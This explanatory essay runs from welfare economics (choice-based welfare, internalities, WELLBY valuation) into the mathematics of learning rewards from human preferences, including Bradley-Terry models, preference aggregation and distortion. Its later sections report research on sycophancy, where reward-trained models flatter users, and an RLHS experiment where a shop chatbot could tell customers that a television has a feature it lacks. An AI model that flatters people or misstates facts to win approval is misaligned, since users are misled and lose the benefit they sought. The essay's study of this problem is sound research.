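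The rule can also leave a good's value undetermined over a wide range. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, recount an experiment in which Kahneman and two colleagues asked students to value a coffee mug. Students who chose between a mug and various sums of money valued it at a median of $3.12. Others, who were given the mug first and asked what they would sell it for, gave a median of $7.12. If one person gave both answers, the rule would rank the mug above $3 and below $8, but would not rank it against $5.

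Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule can rank more pairs of options without sometimes overruling a choice. They also show that when a person's inconsistencies are small, the rule gives nearly the same answers as ordinary welfare economics. Bernheim accepts that some pairs stay unranked because he thinks that inferring well-being from choices and measuring it directly both have serious conceptual problems, and he prefers to define welfare by choice itself.

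One way to narrow the gaps is to discard choices that people make when they misunderstand their options. In Bernheim and Rangel's example, a man picks one option after hearing both described aloud, but picks the other when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, the first choice is the better guide to what he prefers. Similarly, when American visitors to Britain look only to the left and step in front of a car, their choice doesn't show that they prefer to be injured. Identifying these mistakes requires information beyond the choices themselves, such as the lighting or where the visitor looked. Bernheim and Rangel suggest using evidence from psychology and neuroscience, or a simple test of what the person knew.

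Such evidence would disqualify many gym contracts, since members seem to have forecast their own attendance wrongly. It can't settle whether to count a member's plan on Sunday to work out or her decision on Monday to stay at home, since she may understand the workout equally well on both days. One can argue for Sunday's choice because she makes it at a distance from temptation, or for Monday's because people appreciate an experience properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel point out that asking her which choice should count doesn't help, because she has to answer before the moment of temptation, so her answer is another choice made at a distance.

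A person may also make the same error every time. If the diner never learns about the nuts, she will choose the cake at every meal, and the cake will rank above the fruit salad. The rule detects inconsistency, which is only sometimes a sign of error, so it answers Hawtrey's first objection only as far as the outside evidence does. It doesn't answer the second, because people who enjoy cruelty may choose it consistently.

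### Putting a price on the mistake

Suppose a smoker pays $8 for a pack of cigarettes that he values at $9. His apparent gain is $1. But if he overlooks $3 worth of harm to himself, the true figure is

9 − 3 − 8 = −2

and each pack leaves him $2 worse off. Economists call the overlooked harm an internality, by analogy with externalities, which fall on other people. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) accepts the principle, and lists goods that are worse for consumers than they realise among the cases where market prices mislead.

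The $3 is hard to estimate. One method starts from medical evidence. If smoking a pack a day for 55 years, or about 20,000 packs, shortens a smoker's life by six years, and a year of life is worth $100,000, the harm is $600,000, or $30 a pack. Most smokers know that smoking is dangerous and already take much of this harm into account, so only the part they neglect should be corrected for. If a smoker about to light up gives future harm 90 per cent of the weight he would give it when planning ahead, he neglects a tenth of it, or $3 a pack. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi used similar reasoning in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001), and found that even a modest bias could justify a tax of a dollar or more a pack.

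Another method compares ordinary buyers with better-informed ones. In *Regressive Sin Taxes* (2019), Hunt Allcott, Benjamin Lockwood and Dmitry Taubinsky estimated that American households would buy 31 to 37 per cent fewer sugary drinks if they had a dietitian's knowledge of nutrition and perfect self-control. To express such a gap in money, economists calculate the price rise that would cut purchases by the same amount. If a 10 per cent rise cuts purchases by 14 per cent, a 35 per cent cut requires a rise of about 25 per cent. On a $2 bottle, that means buyers overlook roughly 50 cents of harm.

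Both methods depend on disputable judgements. Economists often estimate the value of a year of life from the extra pay that people accept for dangerous jobs, so they correct one set of choices by trusting another. The 90 per cent figure depends on giving the smoker's long-run plans priority over his present craving, and Bernheim and Rangel say that choices alone can't support that kind of judgement.

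A single correction also can't fit everybody. A $3 tax raises the price from $8 to $11, and the smoker stops buying, which saves him $2 a pack. Another smoker may value a pack at $9 after counting all the harm to himself. The tax stops him too, and he loses a gain of $1 a pack.

Where good estimates exist, this is probably the most useful answer to the first objection, because it gives officials a number to work with. It doesn't answer the second, because an official who wanted to subtract a sum for the onlookers' cruelty couldn't learn from medical evidence or a well-informed buyer how large that sum should be.

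### Preferences as evidence

Hausman favours preferences as a measure of welfare but denies that welfare consists in satisfying them. On his view, preferences are evidence of welfare, and we should stop relying on them when that evidence becomes unreliable.

On this view, preferences are good evidence of welfare only when they are self-interested, well informed and free of serious flaws in judgement. Infante and colleagues quote Hausman's list of flaws, which includes overconfidence, inertia, myopia and addiction. The father's preference is not self-interested, because he pays for swimming lessons purely for his daughter's sake, and the diner who orders the cake is not well informed. An employee who forgoes matching money because she never got round to changing the default may know all the facts, but her inertia is a flaw in judgement.

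This seems the most sensible reading of what prices can show, and it explains why the same price can be good evidence about bread and poor evidence about a gym membership. It is less helpful about what to do when the conditions fail. Hausman recommends trying to correct the preferences and measure expected benefit instead, but an economist who does that needs some independent idea of what benefits people.

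Hausman therefore takes the first objection as a warning about when to distrust the evidence. His view is also compatible with the second objection. Even if the onlookers' preference is excellent evidence that they gain from watching, one can still deny that their gain should count, though the reason for denying it has to come from outside his view.

### Whether there is an inner chooser to recover

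Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden think there are often no corrected preferences to find. They use Hausman's term "preference purification" for treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructing what the person would have chosen without the mistakes. This approach pictures a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell. Psychologists have explained much about the shell, but nobody has explained how the agent inside would form its preferences.

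Their main example is a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit from a cafeteria counter depending on which is displayed more prominently. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, the best-known advocates of "nudging" people towards better choices, would ask what Joe would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues imagine a SuperReasoner who has all four but is otherwise just like Joe. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but those facts may not settle which is better overall. If they don't, he can take whichever is displayed more prominently without making an error in reasoning, and his choice depends on the display as much as Joe's does.

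Some economists purify such choices with arithmetic. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed a method in 2001 for cases such as a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent survey answers. Part of the method is to treat the extra weight that people give to losses as a bias and remove it. In the mug experiment, that weight is about

7.12 ÷ 3.12 = 2.3

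If an economist resets the loss-aversion coefficient to 1, the mug is worth $3.12 to the sellers as well. But this assumes that the choosers were right and the sellers wrong. Perhaps people really do mind losing a mug more than they would enjoy gaining one.

The critique is convincing in the mug and cake examples, but it doesn't cover every error. Infante and colleagues make an exception for households that buy the same energy on a more expensive tariff, since the cheaper one is plainly better. The same exception applies to the gym members who overpaid. The smoker is harder to classify, because his plans and his cravings are both his own.

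The three critics accept in *On the Econ within* (2016), a reply to Hausman, that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack. Beck (2023) argues in *The Econ within or the Econ above* that purification can rely on structural rationality instead of an inner agent. Structural rationality concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together, not the process by which she reasons. That is a fair answer to the complaint about psychology, but it doesn't determine what the mug is worth, because a person can make $3.12 and $7.12 consistent by changing either one.

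### Valuing opportunity instead

Robert Sugden would assess people's opportunities instead of how well their preferences are satisfied. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues that each person has an interest in being able to get whatever she might want and be willing to pay for, whether or not her wants are consistent. A cafeteria that sells cake and apples at £2 each gives a customer more opportunity than one that sells only apples at £2. An economist can conclude this without knowing whether the customer will want cake or an apple tomorrow.

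The comparison is easy because the first counter has everything the second has. Comparing a counter of cake and apples with one of soup and apples is much harder, unless the economist knows something about what Joe likes. Some people also want fewer options, like the smartphone users who limited their own screen time with an app. Sugden can welcome the app, since an optional limit is one more thing a person can choose, but the limit works by taking another option away.

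He avoids the first objection by giving up the claim it was raised against. If opportunity is what matters, a market can do well even when people use their opportunities badly, but then its prices don't show how well their lives go. The second objection mostly remains. A market in voluntary exchanges would protect the trainee, who never agreed to the humiliation. But if an actor agreed to play the trainee's part for a paying audience that enjoys real suffering, the show would count as an opportunity like any other.

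### Asking people how satisfied they are

Since 2011 the Office for National Statistics has asked people in its Annual Population Survey, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" They answer on a scale from 0 to 10. A change of one point for one person for one year is a wellbeing year, or WELLBY. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. If a trial finds that a programme raises satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, the benefit to each participant is

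0.2 × £13,000 = £2,600 a year

This is still the government's method. Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) reports that an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, in June 2026 whether she planned to update the guidance. Reeves referred to the 2021 document and said that the new Green Book reaffirms the importance of wellbeing.

The method answers the first objection more directly than any correction to preferences, because it doesn't require anyone to predict what will make them satisfied. Analysts compare the scores of people who have been through something with the scores of similar people who have not. For example, Anglian Water commissioned a study of how flooding affected its customers. The Treasury sets estimates from their life satisfaction beside estimates from surveys of what customers would pay to reduce the risk:

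| Type of flood | From life satisfaction | From stated willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Water inside the home | £42,172 | £32,869 |
| Sewage inside the home | £145,220 | £101,500 |
| Sewage outside the home | £16,375 | £7,200 |

Customers may underestimate how bad a flood will be. But the payment survey asked about a hypothetical reduction in risk, not about a flood itself, and the researchers could not rule out that something else had lowered the flooded customers' satisfaction.

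Money still enters the method through the £13,000 figure. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* explains that the lower end of the range follows the value officials already give to a year of healthy life, and the upper end comes from estimates of what people would pay for higher life satisfaction. Once officials have fixed the figure, though, a one-point gain in life satisfaction counts the same for a rich person as for a poor one, which is an improvement on adding up unweighted pounds.

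Surveys are a poor way to evaluate small changes, such as a slightly safer road, because these barely affect anyone's satisfaction score. Infante and colleagues note that people's answers also depend on what they are thinking about at the time. A survey can therefore reintroduce some of the inconsistency that economists hoped to escape.

Adaptation creates a larger problem. Suppose an injury lowers a man's satisfaction by 2 points in the first year, 1 point in the second and half a point in each of the next eight. He loses 7 WELLBYs over the decade, worth £91,000. An analyst who surveyed him only once, and assumed the effect was the same every year, would put the loss at £260,000 if the survey was in the first year and £65,000 if it was in the tenth.

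HM Treasury tells analysts to allow for adaptation, and repeated surveys can get the total right, but the surveys can't show why the man's ratings recovered. He may have found new things to enjoy, or he may have come to expect less, as Jayamma perhaps did. He may also feel no better than before and have changed only his idea of what deserves a 7.

### Whether the points are all the same size

To average people's scores, an economist has to assume that the steps on the scale are equal. *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) shows that which of two groups ranks as happier can depend on this assumption. Suppose everyone in one town answers "pretty happy", while in another 60 per cent answer "not too happy" and 40 per cent "very happy". If the three categories are scored 1, 2 and 3, the first town averages 2 and the second 1.8. But the answers give only the order of the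 categories, not the distances between them. If "very happy" should be scored 5, the second town averages 2.6 and ranks as the happier one.

In *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang tested nine prominent areas of happiness research, including the effects of marriage, children and disability. In all nine, the data failed to meet the conditions for ranking groups by happiness without further assumptions.

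*Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) replies to Bond and Lang that medians can be compared. The middle person in the first town is pretty happy and the middle person in the second is not too happy, and stretching the scale can't reverse that order. Comparing medians preserves many rankings, but it doesn't solve the problem for the WELLBY, because officials have to add WELLBYs up across people.

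In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) asked how much stretching is realistic. They scored each version of a scale from 0, when all the steps are equal, to 1, when a single step covers the whole range. In their experiments, many people used nearly equal steps, and extreme departures were rare. They also re-ran the analyses in 73 economics papers on wellbeing, with more than 28,000 estimates. About 25 per cent of the results changed sign under some plausible stretching, and about 60 per cent did if any stretching was allowed. Precise estimates were much less likely to change sign.

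This is reassuring about whether a policy helps, at least when the evidence is good, but less so about how much it helps. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the size of one effect relative to another, such as that of unemployment relative to income, can vary greatly even under plausible stretching of the scale. Officials rely on these relative sizes when they convert points into pounds or choose between two programmes by their WELLBYs.

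People may also use the scale differently. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) notes that Bond and Lang assume that everyone turns feelings into answers in the same way, and that comparisons of happiness between people are widely disputed. In a large randomised trial, both groups should contain the same mix of generous and grudging scorers, so a difference between them is still evidence that the programme had an effect. Adding up the gains is harder, because if the same improvement moves one person up by a full point and another by half a point, officials will value the first gain at £13,000 and the second at £6,500. Pigou's argument that large groups are alike on average helps only if their scoring habits are also alike on average.

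Even a perfect scale would not resolve the second objection. If watching strangers being humiliated raised a man's satisfaction by a tenth of a point for a year, the calculated benefit would be £1,300.

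## How AI systems turn human choices into a reward

People answer life satisfaction surveys after they have lived with the results of their choices. AI developers mostly work with choices that people make on the spot, such as which of two answers they like better. Developers turn these choices into a number called a reward and train a system to increase it. The mathematics is close to what economists use to infer value from purchases. Like economists before them, developers have to deal with mistaken choices and disagreement among people.

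### Inferring a goal from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and gradually takes more of those that earn a high reward. Its designers normally write the reward themselves. This is easy for chess, where a win can earn 1 and a loss 0, but much harder for driving, because a good driver balances speed against safety and courtesy in ways that are hard to put into a formula.

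Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from observed behaviour. For example, a program observes a skilled driver and works out the reward the driver seems to be pursuing. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) set out some of the first methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the person being observed acts in the best possible way to achieve their goals, much as an economist assumes that a buyer knows what she is buying.

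Even if a person chooses well, many different goals could explain her behaviour. Suppose a taxi driver pays a £3 toll to save ten minutes. If she chose well, her time is worth at least 30p a minute to her, but it could be worth £3 a minute. Her choice also fits a reward of zero for everything, since a driver who cares about nothing loses nothing by taking the toll road. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This rules out the zero reward, but it is only a rule of thumb. The driver's real goals may well make the toll road only slightly better than the free route.

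Economists have long estimated people's goals from sequences of choices. Rawat (2026) writes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that economists mainly want to understand the world, while reinforcement learning researchers mainly want to act in it. An error in estimating someone's goal gives an economist a wrong understanding of that person, but it makes a developer's machine pursue the wrong goal.

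### From a pick to a score

Chatbot developers usually ask people to compare answers, because people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can define one. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the mathematics.

Developers start with a language model that can already write passable answers. They give it a question, such as "Is my business plan any good?", and collect two answers. One praises the plan, and the other points out that its costs exceed its income. A person called a rater picks the better answer. After repeating this for many questions and raters, developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict the raters' picks. The reward model then scores any answer, including those no rater has seen.

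To connect scores with picks, developers generally use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

chance of picking A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The chance depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent, a gap of 2.2 gives 90 per cent, and a gap of 4.6 gives 99 per cent.

Suppose raters pick the flattering answer about the business plan 70 per cent of the time. Turning the formula round gives the gap:

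ln(0.70 ÷ 0.30) = 0.85

The flattering answer therefore scores 0.85 higher. Training reaches this gap by gradually adjusting the scores to reduce a total penalty. Each comparison adds to the total, and it adds more when the model gave a lower probability to the answer the person chose. Over 100 comparisons that split 70 to 30, the total is 61.1 if the model gives the more popular answer a 70 per cent chance of being chosen, and 63.9 if it gives it 80 per cent.

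Economists call the same formula a logit model and use it to infer value from purchases. If shoppers choose a blue kettle over a red one 70 per cent of the time at equal prices, the blue kettle scores 0.85 higher. If the split falls to 50–50 when the blue kettle costs £2 more, that 0.85 gap is worth £2. AI answers have no price, so developers can't convert a gap in scores into money.

In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With an ideal training process, the odds of one answer over another change by a simple rule:

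new odds = old odds × e^(strength × gap in scores)

Developers choose the strength, which is higher when the penalty is weaker. Suppose the model was equally likely to flatter or to be accurate before training. At a strength of 1, it will flatter 70 per cent of the time, as often as raters preferred flattery. At a strength of 5, it will flatter almost 99 per cent of the time, even though raters preferred the accurate answer in 30 per cent of comparisons.

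### Mistakes as random noise

The Bradley-Terry formula allows for one kind of mistake. It describes a rater who has a true value for each answer, adds a random error to each value, and picks the answer with the larger total. Her errors are equally likely to favour either answer, and they change her pick most often when the two answers are nearly equal in value.

That is reasonable for slips of attention. Suppose instead that every rater wants an accurate answer, but only three in ten check the figures in the business plan, and the rest assume the plan deserves the praise. The picks still split 70 to 30, and the flattering answer still scores 0.85 higher. The comparisons would look the same if 70 per cent of raters simply liked praise, so the reward model learns a shared mistake as if it were a value.

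More data doesn't correct errors that most people share. With a hundred times as many comparisons, the margin of error around 0.85 shrinks to a tenth of its size, but the estimate stays at 0.85, because a larger sample only averages out random errors.

A common way to clean the data makes the problem worse. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often keep only the majority's pick for each pair of answers and treat the disagreement as noise. If each of three raters independently picks the flattering answer 70 per cent of the time, the majority will pick it 78 per cent of the time, and the gap in scores rises from 0.85 to 1.29. With enough raters per pair, the majority would almost never pick the accurate answer.

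The standard method has worked well for tasks on which raters largely agree. Most people can tell which of two paragraphs is easier to read, and few will make the same mistake. The assumption that raters' mistakes are random noise is weakest when raters can't easily check what they are judging, as with a business plan, and developers have observed sycophancy, in which AI systems flatter their users.

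### Why behaviour alone can't separate values from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a more capable program could not work out from behaviour alone which human choices are mistakes, however much behaviour it observed.

They describe a person by two things: what she values, and a "planner", which is the process that turns her values into actions and includes all her errors. An observer sees only the actions. Take the diner with the nut allergy, who orders the cake. Many pairs of values and planners lead to the same order:

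| What she values | How she chooses | Her order |
|---|---|---|
| Cake with nuts | Picks what she values most | Cake |
| Avoiding nuts | Picks sensibly, but has a false belief about the cake | Cake |
| Nothing at all | Orders cake whatever her values are | Cake |
| Avoiding cake | Always picks what she values least | Cake |

Any behaviour is consistent with any set of values, because a planner (the process that turns values into actions) could ignore those values and still produce the behaviour. Observed actions therefore cannot rule out any set of values unless the observer assumes something about the planner.

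Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest pair, as scientists usually do when several theories fit the same data, doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any pair that fits the diner's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce everything she does, so it can't be much shorter than a plain list of her actions. Two absurd pairs are barely longer than that list: "She values nothing and does what is on the list" and "She values doing exactly what is on the list, and does it." Both are therefore among the simplest pairs available.

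The sensible pair is probably longer, because it has to describe human error in detail. It would have to include, for example, that an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, can change how much that person will pay for a product, and that the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a reasoned conjecture, since nobody can write down the sensible pair and measure its length. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, so the results hold only for languages that meet the two researchers' definition of reasonable.

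One of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. If both parts of the sensible pair are reversed, the diner values the opposite of what she really values and acts against those reversed values, with her usual errors. The reversed pair predicts the same actions and is at most slightly longer. Simplicity therefore gives a program almost no basis for choosing her true values over their exact opposite.

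Asking the diner what she values doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is more behaviour to interpret. She may be mistaken about herself, so an observer has to assume how far to trust her. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations. He argues that we still wouldn't know how to extract what the person wants. Better prediction doesn't help, because a perfect model of a person would reproduce her mistakes. To do better than she does, a machine needs to know which parts of her behaviour to discard, which is why Christiano calls the account of her errors "the main affair".

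The conclusion resembles Robbins's view that there is a logical gulf between what people value and what they ought to value. Armstrong and Mindermann cite David Hume, who made a similar point in the eighteenth century. But their result doesn't mean that values are unknowable. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and think a machine would have to start with some of them.

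RLHF has one built in already, the assumption that errors are random. Without it, the picks would not determine the scores at all.

### Supplying the errors, or learning them

Developers could tell the program how people make mistakes. For example, an observer who knows that American visitors to Britain look the wrong way for traffic can infer that a visitor who steps in front of a car wants to cross the road.

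In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested how much knowing the ways a person is irrational helps a program infer that person's values. They simulated people with eight kinds of fault, including short-sightedness, excessive optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. Each simulated person acted in a small artificial world, and the program tried to infer their values. With real people, the researchers could not have checked the program's answers, because they would not have known the true values.

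When the program treated the faults as random noise, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. In one case, a short-sighted agent goes to a small reward nearby because it can't see a larger one further off. A program that treats all errors as random infers that the nearby reward is about as good as the distant one. When the program modelled the right kind of fault but got its severity wrong, it still did much better in many cases than when it treated the faults as noise.

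Chan and colleagues also found that a person with a known fault can reveal more about their values than a perfectly rational one. In a driving simulation, far-sighted drivers merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their values. A short-sighted driver who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake, but one who cared less did not. Watching the most short-sighted driver removed about half of the program's uncertainty about which of four sets of values was correct, while watching the far-sighted one removed almost none. This is encouraging when we know the fault, and economists have described many human faults in detail. But real people have several faults at once, and there is no complete list of them.

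The other approach is to learn the errors from data along with the values. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A program that assumes random errors can't detect that the student underestimated the work. One that assumes the student overvalues immediate pleasures might infer that he enjoys long nights of writing, and delete the draft so that he can write it again.

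Since nobody can learn both things from behaviour alone, Shah and colleagues added assumptions. They supposed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They then tried two further assumptions separately: that the program already knows the person's values in some tasks, and that the person is close to rational. They tested the methods on twelve kinds of simulated agent moving around a grid with rewards or penalties on seven squares. A program inferred each agent's values and acted on them, and the researchers measured how much of the maximum reward it earned:

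| What the program assumed about errors | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| The agent makes none | 67% |
| Errors are random noise | 80% |
| Errors learned from tasks with known values | 90% |
| Errors learned, starting from a nearly rational agent | 86% |
| Errors learned, with no such starting point | 3% |

The last row is consistent with the impossibility result, since learning the errors helped only when the program started from an assumption. Learning them also required an approximate method of planning, which lowered performance. When the agent was in fact rational, an exact method earned 98 per cent of the maximum, while the program that learned from known values earned 87 per cent. Shah and his colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit, at least with the methods of the time.

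Methods that infer a reward from human choices make assumptions similar to those economists make. When two tariffs supply the same energy, we know a household wants the cheaper one, so we can see how often people choose wrongly. But people may err quite differently when they choose a career or judge an answer about a business plan. The assumption that people plan the same way across tasks therefore seems the most likely to fail, and experiments on simulated agents can't test it.

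### Adding up people who disagree

Now suppose raters make no mistakes but want different things. Of 100 people comparing two answers, 60 prefer A by 1 unit and 40 prefer B by 5 units. If their gains can be compared, which many economists doubt, A is worth a total of 60 units to the people who prefer it, and B is worth 200 to the people who prefer it. But if everyone always picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons and gets a reward 0.41 higher than B's.

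Random errors in people's choices help here. If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, those with the slight preference pick A only 73 per cent of the time, while the others pick B more than 99 per cent of the time. A then wins only 44 per cent of comparisons, so B gets the higher score. A's supporters show that they don't care much by choosing inconsistently. If everyone were twice as decisive, A would win 53 per cent of comparisons and get the higher score again, so more careful raters can produce a worse result for the group.

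In general, pooled comparisons can't show how much people care. Imagine that two-thirds of people prefer A by 1.1 units, and so pick it 75 per cent of the time, while the other third prefer B by 10 units and practically always pick it. A wins half of the comparisons, as it would if everybody were indifferent. Yet choosing B over A would make people better off by an average of 2.6 units.

Asking each rater a second question would help to distinguish an indifferent group from a divided one. Shown a similar pair, indifferent raters will repeat their first pick half of the time, while raters in the divided group will repeat it about three-quarters of the time. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population. The time a rater takes to decide can also indicate how strongly she feels.

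### A voting rule inside the reward model

With more than two answers, a reward model combines raters' preferences by the Borda count, a rule that the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed for elections in the eighteenth century. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets a point for every rival ranked below them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that training on pooled comparisons ranks answers in the same way. Parts of the mathematics date back to 1929.

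With unlimited data and complete freedom to set each score, training ends when the model's predicted average win rate for each answer equals the actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the answers in order of their actual average win rates.

Suppose 55 raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 45 rank them B, C, A. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each answer wins:

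| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | – | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Answer B | 45 | – | 100 | 72.5 |
| Answer C | 45 | 0 | – | 22.5 |

B gets the highest score, although a majority prefers A to each of the others. That may be a good outcome, because nobody ranks B last, while 45 people rank A last. Borda's rule tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable, and these can be bland.

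But C might be a clumsier wording of B. Without C, A would have beaten B by 55 to 45, so the near-copy changed the winner without adding anything a user would want. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, and the number in the sample can affect the scores. Researchers have proposed giving less weight to answers that resemble many others, but this requires a definition of resemblance.

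Real reward models also can't set each answer's score independently, as the proof assumes they can, because they compute every score from the same set of parameters. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that some models of this kind can give the lower score to an answer that every rater prefers.

### The worst-case loss of welfare

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much a group can lose when developers see only comparisons between answers. They score each person's benefit from an answer from 0 to 1, then divide the highest average benefit any system could achieve by the average the trained system achieves. A training method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, people get on average half the benefit they could have had.

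The result depends on how decisive people are, which the researchers call β. At β = 5, someone for whom one answer is worth 1 and the other 0 will pick the better one 99.3 per cent of the time. If each person makes a single comparison, every possible method has a distortion of at least

(β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^−β) ÷ (1 − e^−β)

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. No method can then guarantee more than about 40 per cent of the best achievable average. As β grows, so does the possible loss, for the same reason that decisive raters were a problem in the example of the 60 and the 40.

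RLHF does worse than this minimum. When β is large, its distortion is at least about twice the minimum, even without the penalty for moving away from the original model. With the penalty, its distortion can grow exponentially with β. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the minimum for large β. It searches for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a head-to-head comparison, so it would choose A in the three-answer example. With only two answers, it still picks the one that wins more often, so if everyone always picks the answer they prefer, it would not choose B, despite the 40 people who strongly prefer it.

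The worst cases may be rare, and the subtitle of a 2026 paper by Kazusato Oko and colleagues calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". A more serious limit is that these theorems depend on the noise assumption. They measure what a group loses when its members' preferences conflict, and they count a satisfied preference as a benefit even if it is based on a mistake that everyone shares.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) object that RLHF largely avoids the question of how to combine people's preferences, and can give minorities too little weight. They would estimate each person's preferences separately and maximise a weighted sum, using openly chosen weights. These weights serve the same purpose as the distributional weights in government appraisal. Developers could also limit how much any one person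 may lose. Compared with tossing a coin between the two answers, choosing B leaves each of the 60 people half a unit worse off, and choosing A leaves each of the 40 people 2.5 units worse off. A limit of 1 unit would therefore allow B and forbid A.

Making the weights visible is an improvement, because people can at least argue about them. But it doesn't solve the problem of comparing how strongly different people hold their preferences. If developers infer strength of preference from how consistently someone chooses, a rater who concentrates hard will look like one who cares a great deal.

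### Choices compared with written instructions

Despite these problems, choices can still be better evidence than what people write about themselves. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked American adults to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, such as a certain sum and an 80 per cent chance of a larger one. The participants then wrote instructions for an AI system that would make similar choices for them. Their bonus could depend on what the AI chose, so they had a reason to write useful instructions. Finally, they made 13 new choices themselves.

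The economists gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 each person's first 13 choices, and another copy the written instructions. Across the 267 people analysed, the copy with the choices correctly predicted 74 per cent of the later choices, and the copy with the instructions predicted 71 per cent. The difference is statistically significant but small, about 0.4 of a choice out of 13. With no information about the person, the AI predicted 65 per cent. Giving it just two of the more difficult choices worked as well as giving it the instructions. A standard economic model with logit errors did about as well as the AI, at 75 per cent.

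People seem to have had trouble putting their preferences into words. When the AI wrote instructions from a person's first 13 choices, another copy of the AI that saw only those instructions predicted 73 per cent of the person's later choices. Participants were also poor judges of which method suited them. Where one method did better, only 56 per cent of participants had chosen to rely on it, which is not significantly better than guessing.

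The experiment measured how well an AI predicts people's choices, but an accurate prediction doesn't show that the choice is good for anyone. For example, some people prefer a certain sum to an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, but switch to the larger sum when both chances are divided by four, to 25 and 20 per cent. Standard theory treats the switch as inconsistent. An AI that learns from choices may reproduce it, which would count as a success on Ellis and Huang's measure. Similarly, a gym member's past contracts might predict very well which contract she will sign next year, but she would overpay again.

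The economists acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when her instructions and her choices conflict. They gave the AI both. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the written instructions 67 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49 per cent.

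## What happens when AI is trained on approval

A reward model's score measures only people's approval, so it can't confirm developers' hope that an AI system with a higher score will also serve its users better. To check, researchers have to measure the benefit separately, for example by finding out whether a customer who liked the advice ended up with the right product.

In many of these studies, what people approved of differed from what benefited them. The gap was very wide in training experiments designed to look for it, and narrower in studies of ordinary chatbots.

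Much of the research concerns sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this makes its answers less accurate or harms the users' interests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts that Ethan Perez and colleagues found that larger language models more often repeated a user's preferred answer, and that Mrinank Sharma and colleagues then studied the behaviour in five AI assistants. Sharma's team also found that human raters, and the models trained on their choices, often preferred a well-written sycophantic answer.

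### Rating advice before and after the outcome

A shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution asks a shop's chatbot which of three sets has it. None of them does, but if the chatbot says one does, the shopper leaves the conversation pleased and finds out at home that the set doesn't have it.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models as shop assistants in situations like this. The assistant could see every product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. During training, a larger language model played the customers and picked the better of two conversations. In one version it picked as soon as the conversation ended, and in the other it first learned how the purchase had turned out.

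The researchers also calculated how much each customer really gained. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product without the required feature scores −1. For a product with the feature, the score is the lowest price of any such product divided by the price paid. A customer who needs an 8K set and pays $1,000 when the cheapest costs $800 scores 0.8.

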